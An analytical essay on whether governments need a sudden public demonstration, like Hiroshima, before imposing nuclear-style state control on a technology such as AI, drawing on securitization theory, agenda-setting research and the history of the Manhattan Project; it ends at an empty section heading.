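# Whether Governments Need a Decisive Demonstration Before Treating a Technology Like Nuclear Weapons

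## What securitization means and how to recognize the nuclear kind

Governments leave most new technologies to companies and universities and regulate them piecemeal, if at all, but the United States treated atomic energy differently. According to EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established*, President Harry Truman signed the law creating the commission on 1 August 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. From then on, no American company could own plutonium or a plant able to make enough of it for a bomb.

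Artificial intelligence has had a different history so far. As of December 2026, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still build the frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time) and sell access to them, even after the US government's measures that year. Yet comparisons with the bomb are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. One common explanation for why governments haven't treated AI like the bomb is that AI has had no Hiroshima, no single event that made its power obvious to everyone at once. Testing that explanation requires knowing what it means to treat a technology "like nuclear weapons", what would count as a Hiroshima, and what kind of cause a Hiroshima is supposed to be.

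### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory most fully in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that a danger becomes a security issue only when somebody presents it as one and others agree. People sometimes accept a threat that the facts don't support. *'Securitization' revisited*, by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, gives the example of George W. Bush, who convinced a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. People can also be slow to accept a real threat, which many of those who fear advanced AI think is happening now.

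*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) sets out the theory's five parts, then applies them to American speech about AI. A speaker tells an audience that some threat endangers the survival of something valued, usually the nation. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker gains room for extraordinary measures. The atomic case fits easily enough: Truman and his officials were the speakers, atomic attack was the threat, the United States was what needed protection, Congress was the audience, and the state monopoly was the extraordinary measure.

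The audience is the vaguest of these parts because a speaker may face several at once. Balzacq and his co-authors cite Paul Roe's account of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair never won the public's moral support, but Parliament formally agreed, and the invasion went ahead. A peacetime monopoly over a technology needs that formal consent, at least in a democracy, so polls showing public alarm prove little on their own.

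An alarmed speech is therefore only a securitizing move, an attempt that may fail. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, interprets the 1998 book as saying that such moves become securitizations through the audience's consent. How much has to happen after that is less clear. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, found two standards on neighboring pages of the book. On one page, Buzan and his colleagues define securitization by existential threats, emergency action and the breaking of rules. On the page before, they require only that the case for an existential threat win enough support to make emergency measures possible, even if no one adopts them.

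Floyd's own test for securitization requires action. A speaker must identify a threat, the speaker or someone under the speaker's orders must then change what they do, and the speaker must justify the change by that threat. Floyd does not require an audience to approve. Omitting the audience goes too far for a question about legislation, where somebody has to win a vote, but she is right to require action here.

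Official language is an especially poor guide to whether governments treat AI like nuclear weapons. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, analyzed official AI texts from the United States, the European Union and China. They describe all three as having securitized AI, and the texts do share a vocabulary of safety and risk. But the most influential terms in each set of texts concern ordinary matters, not the kind of controls governments place on plutonium: conformity assessments and notified bodies in the EU, education and employment in the United States, and the labelling of generated content in China.

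Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish the language of threat from the language of risk. A speaker using the language of threat names a direct danger to survival and asks for exceptional measures, including secrecy. A speaker using the language of risk describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions and safety margins. Across 25 American statements from government, technical organizations and the press, they found "regulation" together with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. Officials can talk about a technology's risks for years without asking for exceptional measures.

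Extraordinary measures can be legal. For liberal democracies, Floyd counts new laws or emergency powers that are acceptable only because of the threat, as well as the use of an existing security apparatus on a new kind of problem. Congress created the atomic monopoly through ordinary legislative procedure, but the contents of the law were extraordinary.

### Six markers of nuclear-style control

Scholars have applied the idea of securitization to many issues besides weapons, including migration and HIV/AIDS. For migration, McDonald describes tighter borders and military deployments. The comparison with atomic energy needs a narrower term, so "nuclear-style securitization" here means state control of a technology on the model of the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Six markers identify it.

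| Marker | What Congress did in 1946 |
|---|---|
| Secrecy imposed by law | Restricted all data on atomic weapons and on making their explosive material, until the Commission cleared the data for publication; disclosure with intent to injure the United States could bring the death penalty |
| State control of key materials and production | Took title to all plutonium and enriched uranium, and made the Commission sole owner of every plant able to produce a bomb's worth |
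| A dedicated agency with legal powers and a budget | Created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission, with powers to subpoena witnesses, inspect work and requisition materials |
| Vetting of personnel | Required an FBI investigation of "character, associations, and loyalty" for Commission staff and for anyone whose work under its contracts or licenses involved restricted data |
| A ban or license requirement for private work | Banned private atomic weapons and most private production of bomb material; required a license for most other uses of atomic energy |
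| Emergency-scale public spending | Authorized "such sums as may be necessary", without a ceiling |

The entry on spending is the weakest because an open-ended authorization only permits spending. The amounts Congress then appropriated are what show the scale of the effort. In any other case, too, spending should count as evidence only if the government actually provided the money.

The monopoly also left some room for private business. Congress told the Commission to support private research, exempted much research and development from licensing, and allowed contractors to operate government-owned plants. So the involvement of companies is not enough to determine whether a government has nuclear-style control. A state that owned the largest AI data centers and hired companies to run them would meet the marker for control of production, but a state that bought AI services from companies that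 owned the data centers would not.

The markers need some adapting to fit AI. Advanced computing chips are the nearest equivalent to bomb material, and Hatz found several proposals to control them that were modeled on nuclear controls. Another candidate is a trained model's weights, the files that hold its learned parameters. A marker can be partly met, as when a license requirement covers exports but not domestic work. Measures count only if they have legal force or involve actual spending, which excludes voluntary promises and announced plans. Under Floyd's third condition, the government must also have justified the measure by citing the threat, so a chip subsidy defended as a jobs program is industrial policy, however large.

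One objection to this yardstick is that AI might score low because it differs in kind from nuclear weapons. Critics of the analogy whom Hatz cites point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private actors do much of the research. The objection is fair. A low score shows that governments did not take the nuclear path, but it does not show whether the reason was the lack of a shock or the nature of the technology.

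The markers are also national. When humanity, rather than one country, needs protection, scholars speak of macrosecuritization. *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) examines the term and notes that it is difficult to find an audience for a claim on behalf of the whole world. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) treats the history of the bomb as a case of failure at the global level. According to the article's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, leading scientists called for international control of atomic energy, but this failed because Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. After Hiroshima, the bomb came under a very strict national regime but no global one. A demonstration therefore does not guarantee the response that the most frightened observers want.

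### What counts as a demonstration

In the first section of the 1946 Act, Congress called the atomic bomb's military significance "evident". A few lines later it conceded that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society. This contrast helps define a demonstration event, which is a sudden, public and hard-to-dispute display of what a technology can do. To be comparable with Hiroshima, the display must also be plainly relevant to survival.

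Suddenness matters because people get used to gradual change, in which each step looks like a small addition to the last. Publicity matters because it creates common knowledge, the state in which everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. A legislator who votes for emergency powers takes less of a risk if colleagues and voters have all seen the same event. It also matters that the event is hard to dispute, because some opponents would gain from denying it. Finally, the event must bear on survival, which rules out many impressive displays. The 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the world chess champion was sudden, public and beyond dispute, but it didn't threaten any state.

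A forecast does not count as a decisive demonstration, even if it is correct and comes from a distinguished source. The physicist Leó Szilárd warned policymakers about atomic bombs before any existed, and they had to decide whether to believe him. A secret briefing can overwhelm the people who attend it, but it gives them no evidence they can show to others. The first atomic test, in New Mexico in July 1945, was as sudden and conclusive as the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks later, but it could not sway the public or legislators because the government kept it secret.

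Accidents are harder to classify. A reactor fire or a software failure may be sudden and public, but it usually shows that a system broke, and the natural remedy is a safety rule. An accident would count as a demonstration only if it displayed a power that could endanger a country. Otherwise it may still be a focusing event, the policy-studies term for a sudden event that moves an issue up the political agenda. It may also be a warning shot, which reveals a danger while there is still time to prevent something worse.

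Securitization theory gives demonstration events a modest role. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, lists three conditions that Buzan and his colleagues thought would help a securitizing move succeed: the claim follows the usual form of a security argument, the speaker has authority, and the alleged threat has features that make the claim easier to accept. A demonstration event falls under the third condition, and people still have to interpret it. McDonald discusses work on the television images of September 11, which by one account were central to how Americans came to see the danger, but he notes that images are ambiguous and that nobody fully controls what viewers conclude from them.

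The fourth property is easy to apply circularly. If we call an event "plainly relevant to survival" because governments reacted strongly to it, then demonstrations cause strong reactions by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. The judgment has to rest on what the event displayed and what observers could know at the time, not on later policy.

### Necessary, sufficient, or only faster

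Securitization theory does not settle whether a shock is needed. According to a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, securitization describes a process and is far from a fully specified causal theory. McDonald makes the related criticism that the framework focuses on the moment of intervention and neglects how a sense of threat can build over time. Answering the causal question therefore requires historical evidence. People who say that governments "need a Hiroshima" may mean any of three things.

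They may mean that a demonstration event is necessary for any government to adopt nuclear-style securitization. One clear counterexample would refute this. It would be a government that met most of the six markers for a technology whose power nobody had yet displayed in public. The Second World War is the obvious place to look. In the 1946 Act, Congress ordered the transfer to the new Commission of the property of the Manhattan Engineer District, the army organization that had built the bomb, so at least part of the state apparatus existed before Hiroshima. A defender of the claim can reasonably answer that a secret wartime project differs from a peacetime law, but this limits the claim to permanent legislation.

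Or they may mean that a shock is sufficient, so that nuclear-style securitization follows any demonstration event. An event with all four properties would refute this claim if a government still left most of the markers unmet afterwards. The test has to allow for time, since even after Hiroshima the American law took 360 days. It also has to apply to a particular government, because the same event may suffice in Washington but not in London. A state that had tight controls before the event has little left to change, so its inaction afterwards is weak evidence against the claim.

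The most modest view is that a shock only speeds up measures that were already coming. This contradicts the claim that a shock is necessary, because the measures would have come without it. The best evidence for this view would be draft bills, budgets and agency plans that predate the event and match what governments did afterwards. The absence of such plans, or a response that departed from them, would be evidence against it.

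Speeches made after the event are much less useful as evidence. Floyd warns that officials might have launched the policies that follow an alarm anyway, and that speakers may be insincere and seeking status or funding. For example, an official who cites Hiroshima to defend a program may have wanted it since 1944, the year before the bombing.

A finding Hatz reports shows how easily the three claims are confused. According to the account she summarizes, radical proposals such as international ownership of atomic energy were taken seriously between 1944 and 1951 because of the bomb's spectacular impact and the sense of crisis. But the period begins before Hiroshima, and one of the proposals is Niels Bohr's appeal to Churchill and Roosevelt, which must have come before the bombing because Roosevelt died in April 1945. Some of the new openness to radical ideas must therefore have come from what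 a few people already knew, not from the explosion.

The hardest cases to judge will be plans that existed but had stalled. If a shock gives a blocked bill its majority, the shock may have been necessary, or it may only have sped up a bill that something else would have unblocked later. Archival evidence can't establish which with certainty.

We can't decide between these claims by looking at AI alone. If AI has had neither a demonstration event nor a state monopoly, that fits the view that a shock is necessary, but it fits equally well with the view that governments hold back because companies own the technology and the public uses it every day. The informative cases are technologies that governments controlled strictly without a prior demonstration, or that had a demonstration but were not strictly controlled afterward.

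## The case that governments need a demonstration

People who think governments need a demonstration like Hiroshima usually start from governments' limited attention. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that a legislature always has more problems than it can deal with, so only some reach the agenda. A danger that grows a little every month is less likely to get attention than a war or a budget deadline. On this view, officials may have left AI to private companies because nothing had forced them to put it first, rather than out of ignorance or indifference.

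Attention is only part of the argument. Officials may also hold back until they know their colleagues are worried too, and they may be unable to tell when a technology has crossed the critical threshold. Either problem would help explain why a single disaster might prompt more government action than years of gradual evidence.

### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the standard version of the argument about attention in 1984. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster*, Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, conditions compete for policymakers' attention. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. According to Brookings, the strongest proposals are thorough, technically workable and easy to carry out. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and the national mood. When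 the three streams come together, a policy window opens, and people who may have been pushing a proposal for years get a short chance to pass it.

A focusing event belongs to the problem stream. Policymakers can also learn that something is wrong from statistics and feedback on existing programs, but Kingdon thought that problems often need "a little push", such as a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. He wrote that disasters can "simply bowl over everything standing in the way" of a place on the agenda.

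Kingdon's theory only partly supports the demonstration thesis. It gives no reason to think that a shock is sufficient, because an event can draw attention to a problem but can't supply a workable bill or a majority. A shock isn't strictly necessary either, since a symbol or a personal experience can sometimes draw that attention instead. The theory fits better with the claim that a proposal has a poor chance of passing without a large event behind it if powerful people would lose a great deal, as they would in a state takeover of an industry.

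Thomas Birkland made Kingdon's loose idea measurable. In 1997 he defined "potential focusing events" as events that are sudden and fairly rare, that do harm or reveal the possibility of it, that concentrate the harm on a particular place or community, and that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. He called them "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract.

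Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the book, he tested whether five factors explained how much attention a disaster received: media coverage, deaths and damage, the disaster's scope, how many people mobilized to discuss it, and the tone of what they said about policy. The model fit earthquakes better than hurricanes, according to the slides, because earthquakes involve more politics.

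His evidence on congressional testimony fits the demonstration thesis less well. When a hearing concerned a specific earthquake, witnesses talked mainly about disaster relief. When it did not, they talked about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which exists to limit the damage from future earthquakes. At hurricane hearings, they talked about relief whether or not the hearing concerned a specific storm. So disasters did bring attention, but much of it went to repairing the damage. Hiroshima may have been unusual, since Congress had no American city to rebuild and could turn straight to the question of control.

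Some cases support the thesis better. DeLeo and colleagues describe how the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a years-long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. This case fits the thesis fairly closely, because Congress already knew about the problem but had not agreed on a law before the spill. They also credit the attacks of September 11 with changing aviation security worldwide.

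Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium may explain why such deadlocks last. They argue that a small circle of agencies, legislators and companies manages each field of policy, and that little changes while everyone else is paying attention to other things. Change then comes in bursts, when outsiders take an interest and the insiders lose control. This plausibly describes a field in which the companies that build a technology also advise the government on it. But as DeLeo and colleagues point out, the shocks covered by the theory include important court rulings as well as disasters, and a court ruling doesn't demonstrate the power of any technology.

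### Waiting for others to worry

Officials who have noticed the danger may still do nothing, because it is risky to be the only one who speaks up. An official who calls for a state monopoly on advanced AI and finds that nobody agrees will look hysterical and may lose influence over everything else.

The classic statement of this problem is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, was writing mainly about AI researchers and the public, but his argument applies just as well to legislators.

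Yudkowsky begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. He thinks people were afraid of looking panicky, so each tried to seem calm while checking on the others, who seemed calm for the same reason.

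He argues that a fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. But everyone hears it together, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

The same logic can keep a legislature from acting even when most of its members are already convinced. Suppose 60 of 100 senators privately believe that the government should take control of advanced AI, but each will say so in public only if at least 40 others are likely to do the same. Since nobody has spoken yet, each expects to be alone and stays quiet, which reinforces the others' expectation. A public event could end the silence without changing anyone's mind about the danger, if it led each of the 60 to expect the rest to speak.

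Yudkowsky predicted that AI would never produce such an alarm, because its advances would always be open to argument. He observed that the first impressive things machines manage to do tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, people mostly learned that a computer could play chess without anything like general intelligence. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, impressed him more because its methods seemed more general, but people could still argue that Go had also turned out to be easier than expected.

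He also did not expect experts to settle the matter in time. Some leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it with their current tools, but by then it would be almost here. Experts have misjudged their own fields before. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

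Later events fit this part of the prediction. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, lists feats that people once proposed as signs that AGI was close, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. Machines have now done all of these, but no general agreement followed that AGI was imminent, and a feat can serve as an alarm only if people have agreed beforehand on what it means.

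However, governments may need less than Yudkowsky had in mind. To support emergency controls, a senator would only need to believe that existing systems can endanger the country, not that AGI is near. A large AI-run attack on a power grid might establish that danger without settling anything about AGI. So someone can accept Yudkowsky's account of why people wait and still expect an alarm.

Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that people escape danger in this way. In a filmed rerun of part of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though a real fire alarm was ringing. In another experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace also notes that Darley and Latané favored a somewhat different explanation from Yudkowsky's, in which other people's calm keeps a person from seeing the smoke as dangerous.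 If that is right, some of the quiet senators are not worried in private either, and need better evidence more than permission.

Grace thinks that societies usually respond to danger through accumulating evidence, growing discussion and a few people willing to risk embarrassment. Fear of looking foolish slows this response but doesn't stop it. In the example of the 60 senators, her disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how many others each senator needs before speaking. If every senator needs 40 companions, none will speak without an event. But if five would speak alone, ten more would join once those five had spoken, another 20 once 15 had, and the last 25 once 35 had, then all 60 would end up speaking without an event.

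Real legislatures probably contain both bold and timid members, which favors Grace. But a chain like this is fragile, because it stops if the first five lose their seats or if one of the later groups is a little more cautious. Grace concedes that the ordinary process doesn't look obviously adequate for AI. A reader commenting on *Beyond fire alarms*, the copy of her essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that alarms may well be rare for most real dangers, and that this is the problem. Creating common knowledge takes effort, so it rarely happens unless someone has already worked on a way to do it.

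### Thresholds that leave no trace

Even attentive officials who trust one another need to know when to act. With nuclear weapons this was fairly simple, because a country had either exploded a bomb or it hadn't, and an explosion leaves physical evidence. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point calls this property "threshold observability" and argues that advanced AI lacks it. American and British aircraft detected the Soviet test of 1949 by collecting radioactive debris on paper filters. Some senior American officials refused to believe the test had happened until they saw corroborating intelligence, but it was a question that evidence could settle.

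The article predicts no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. Governments have trouble judging a rival's progress, as their surprise at the Chinese company DeepSeek's low-cost models showed. Even the country that built a superintelligence might take some time to recognize it. Anyone could see what had happened at Hiroshima, but the effects of superintelligence could be slow to appear, since general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through the economy.

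Opponents of drastic legislation can always say that it is too early, but that argument is hard to sustain after an atomic explosion. When a technology's capability rises gradually, opponents can make the same argument at every stage, and a moderate legislator has no obvious point at which to start rejecting it.

One weakness of this argument is that the threshold is invisible partly because nobody has built the means to detect it. Governments had to build the air filters that detected atomic tests, put them on aircraft and fly them in the right places. They could likewise create an artificial threshold for AI by requiring developers to test models for specified dangerous abilities and agreeing beforehand which results would trigger which controls. This would work poorly against a secret foreign program, but a government could apply it to companies in its own territory.

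But uncertainty about how far a rival has progressed can also lead officials to act without waiting for proof.

### Twelve small reports and one large one

Gradual evidence may also fail because decision-makers interpret it to fit what they already believe. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) proposed that they tend to do this especially when the information is ambiguous and they feel confident. He didn't think this was necessarily irrational, because no theory fits all the evidence and someone who changed their mind at every discrepancy would get nowhere. He noted that Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain both fitted each Nazi action into their own views of Germany, and that Churchill's view happened to be right.

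In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book based on articles for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) argues that analysts most easily absorb information into an existing view when it arrives in small pieces. No single piece is enough to change the analyst's mind, and the pieces' combined meaning is lost if nobody looks at them together. He draws on the American intelligence agencies' own review of their performance before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973.

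Suppose an official thinks the odds that a technology endangers the country are 1 to 100, and rethinks policy only when a single report at least doubles those odds. Over a year, twelve monthly reports each raise the odds by 20%. None doubles them, so the official never reconsiders. Yet together the reports have multiplied the odds by 1.2 to the 12th power, or about 8.9, which raises the probability of danger from about 1% to about 8%. A single report that multiplied the odds by nine would have left the official with almost the same belief, but it would have triggered a rethink at once.

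The requirement that the odds double is sensible enough, since reopening a settled policy takes time and political capital. The mistake is in the comparison. The official judges each report against the last one, so the starting point creeps upward unnoticed. Other ways of comparing the same twelve reports give different results:

| What the official compares | Largest change in the odds | Result |
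|---|---|---|
| Each report with the one before | 1.2 times | Never rethinks |
| Each batch of three with the batch before | 1.7 times | Never rethinks |
| A running total since the last rethink | 2.1 times | Rethinks after reports 4, 8 and 12 |
| All twelve reports with the original estimate | 8.9 times | Rethinks once, after report 12 |

An office that reviewed the evidence every quarter and started afresh each time would therefore miss a ninefold change. Keeping a running total reverses the conclusion that the demonstration thesis draws from the example. An official who kept one would first rethink policy in month four, eight months before a colleague who waited for a single large report at the end of the year. Gradual progress would then be an advantage, because it would give the government more time.

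The multiplication is also valid only if every report contains new evidence. If all twelve repeat the same laboratory result, the odds should rise only once, and an official is right to give the later reports no weight. People who have followed a danger closely for years can forget how much of what they read is repetition.

Different government offices probably fit different rows of the table, and which row fits best is an empirical question. Annual threat assessments exist partly to make someone look at the accumulated evidence as a whole. Staff turnover may help too. Heuer observes that analysts who watch a problem from its unclear beginnings are at a disadvantage compared with policymakers who first meet it later, when the information is better. A newly elected government might therefore react to an accumulated danger as if it were new, even without an event to prompt it. But colleagues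 can't see a running total in one official's head, so the problem of the silent senators remains.

### Disasters that changed nothing

People usually cite Hiroshima, Sputnik and September 11 as examples of decisive shocks because policy changed afterward, which weakens them as evidence. A fair count would also include shocks that didn't change policy and policy changes that happened without a shock.

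DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters fail to produce the mobilization that moves an issue up the agenda. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy, because the issue is divisive and each side promotes its own account of the problem. The research that DeLeo and colleagues review also suggests that policy windows open when experience with a problem accumulates, and that a single event is usually not enough. Even when a legislature passes a law, the law may only add money to existing programs.

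All of this is strong evidence against the claim that shocks are sufficient, but they could still be necessary, since a necessary condition can often be present without producing the outcome. To test whether shocks are necessary, a researcher should start with the policies and check whether a shock came before each one. Choosing cases by their outcome is legitimate for this purpose, but the researcher has to include all the cases with that outcome, even any that had no shock.

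One such case is the American response to avian influenza. The outbreak that began in 2003 never infected more than 120 people worldwide in a year. Yet DeLeo and colleagues found that even small rises in cases were associated with more discussion in Congress, and earlier research had concluded that avian influenza led to fairly robust policy change there. Legislators had a recent example in mind, since SARS, another new disease, had just killed more than 770 people. But they responded to avian influenza before it had caused a pandemic, mostly because of what the virus might do later.

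COVID-19 is harder to classify. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one area, and officials knew about it before the public did. Hiroshima would also fail the last criterion, since President Truman had known about the bomb for months. Still, the pandemic dominated the policy agenda, and between March and August 2020 Congress enacted eleven laws in response, including one that authorized $2 trillion. A slow-moving danger can evidently lead to emergency-scale spending. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that bad indicators that accumulate fast enough can have much the same effect as a sudden event, which makes suddenness a matter of degree.

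However, those eleven laws paid for relief, testing and care, and none reorganized institutions to prevent another pandemic. One can therefore reasonably defend the demonstration thesis as a claim about nuclear-style controls rather than policy in general. Preparing for influenza or sending out relief money benefits many people and takes little from anyone in particular, while nuclear-style controls take production away from its owners, who can be expected to resist. Such controls plausibly need a stronger impetus, but research on disasters can't confirm this because floods and oil spills hardly ever lead a government to take over an industry.

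## The case that fear of a rival is enough: atomic programs before Hiroshima

The United States began an industrial program to build atomic bombs in 1942, three years before the first one exploded. This is the main counterexample to the claim that governments need a demonstration. It also suggests that governments may take drastic action because they fear an enemy will develop a technology first. Some people expect the same fear to bring advanced AI under state control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a possible national AI project in the United States and compares it to the Manhattan Project, which began partly because American leaders feared that Nazi Germany would build the bomb first.

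### From $6,000 to $2 billion

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in their Berlin laboratory. Physicists soon realized that each split, or fission, released neutrons as well as energy, and that those neutrons might split more atoms in a growing chain reaction. Such a reaction could in principle power a bomb, but few people were sure of it.

The US government was slow to respond. When the physicist Enrico Fermi briefed the Navy in March 1939, the Navy asked only to be kept informed, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's account of the project. That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written with Szilárd's help, warning that Germany might be working on uranium. Roosevelt did not hear its contents until 11 October. He was noncommittal at first, but changed his mind over breakfast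 the next day and appointed a small Uranium Committee. Its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000 for materials. Szilárd recalled in *America 1938 through November 1940* (1960) that the physicists had wanted official recognition to help them raise private money, and that government funding came up through "a comedy of errors".

The first secrecy came from scientists as well. In the spring of 1939 Szilárd's circle asked physicists to stop publishing on fission, but the leading French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused, and most papers continued to appear for another year. In 1940 a committee of American scientists began advising journals on which papers to hold back. Smyth stresses that the arrangement was "purely voluntary". This secrecy may have mattered a good deal. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts that German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and rejected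 it as a material for slowing neutrons, a mistake the withheld American results could have corrected.

Funding stayed small even after war broke out in Europe. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects totaling about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, doubted that a bomb would be worth the effort. He asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and its first two reports, in May and July 1941, gave him little reason to change his mind. According to the first, a bomb could not be expected before 1945.

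A British report by the MAUD Committee (1941) did change it. The committee, a group of scientists, wrote that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief". It now estimated that 25 pounds of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction most easily, would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. It conceded that "the main principle cannot be tested on a small scale" but still recommended the highest priority, noting that Germany had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, another material for slowing neutrons, and that the British approach might occur "to any capable physicist".

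American officials were therefore persuaded by a calculation, and it was too optimistic. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in his overview *The Manhattan Project* that the British physicists underestimated how much uranium a bomb would need, and that German estimates were more accurate.

In September 1941 James Conant, the president of Harvard and effectively Bush's deputy, said, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first," according to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014). On 9 October Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production. In November a third report from the National Academy of Sciences (1941) raised the possibility that fission bombs would dominate warfare within a few years. Roosevelt gave his written "OK" on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl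 Harbor.

The Army then took over. It created the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942 and in September put it under Leslie Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. On 1 December Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plutonium facilities. Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction the next day. On 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. Bush had estimated their cost at $400 million according to Wellerstein, or $500 million according to Gosling's official American history, also titled *The Manhattan Project* (2010).

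The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion in the end. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but turnover was high, and Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. The project's monthly accounts, reproduced in a reader's comment under that article, add up to roughly $1.7 billion by the end of June 1945, so the government had spent about three-quarters of the money before the first test in July. At the average rate of spending in 1944, the $300,000 approved by November 1941 would have lasted about three hours.

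### A race against an unknown opponent

American leaders knew very little about the German program they feared. Bush wrote to Roosevelt on 9 March 1942 that the two countries might be in a race, but that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" and had taken no definite steps to find out. Roosevelt replied two days later that time was "very much of the essence".

The fear of a German bomb had some basis. Germans had discovered fission, and in April 1940 the Uranium Committee heard that a large part of a leading Berlin institute was now working on uranium. But most of the fear came from reasoning about what competent physicists would do in Germany's place. American officials hurried in 1942 because they didn't know how far Germany had got, though similar ignorance about a rival's progress might delay a response to AI.

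A rough calculation shows why. The whole war cost the United States about $300 billion. If its leaders cared as much about preventing a German atomic monopoly as about everything else that money bought, a $400 million project had to improve their chances of preventing one by only a little more than a tenth of a percentage point to be worthwhile. Even at the project's final cost, an improvement of 0.7 points would have been enough. They could therefore justify going ahead even if they thought both a German bomb and an American one unlikely. DuPont's managers thought the odds of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low, but Groves pressed on.

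The Manhattan Project's spending understates the resources it used, however. Wellerstein cites an estimate that in 1943 the project took more than half of the Army's construction labor and steel. A country with less to spare would have needed a much better chance of success to justify a similar effort.

The fear also turned out to be mistaken, since Germany had already decided against a large program. It lasted until an Allied intelligence mission examined the German effort in 1944, when the American project was close to its peak. Fear of Germany explains the project's start better than its continuation. According to *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (2026), Groves told senior project members around March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, which appalled many of the scientists.

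### Scoring the wartime project

The wartime program met four of the six markers of nuclear-style control.

| Marker | The American project before August 1945 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy imposed by law | Strict Army secrecy and wartime press censorship, but voluntary review of scientific papers and no statute specific to atomic information | Partly met |
| State control of key materials and production | The government tried to obtain all available uranium ore and paid for the main plants, which contractors ran | Met |
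| A dedicated agency with legal powers and a budget | The Manhattan Engineer District, created by military order, with a high-priority claim on scarce materials | Met |
| Vetting of personnel | Background checks for workers and political clearance for scientists | Met |
| A ban or license requirement for private work | No general ban or licensing system | Not met |
| Emergency-scale public spending | About $1.7 billion by the end of June 1945 | Met |

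An official progress report in the National Security Archive's collection, apparently from late 1942, describes steps "to procure all available ore" and to develop new sources. The Manhattan Project also vetted people thoroughly. Wellerstein says that it turned away a huge number of applicants at its two main production sites, and *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* says that scientists had to be cleared of communist sympathies. Groves also divided up the research so that even the British scientists on the project couldn't see all of it.

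The project clearly failed only the marker on private work, which is the least informative one because there was hardly any private work to ban. The government was buying the ore, and Smyth remarks that war work of some kind had absorbed most of the country's physicists.

This score refutes the plain version of the necessity claim, because nobody had yet demonstrated the bomb's power, even in private. The government also met Floyd's condition that officials justify such measures by citing a threat, although it gave that justification to very few people.

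### Same physics, different decisions

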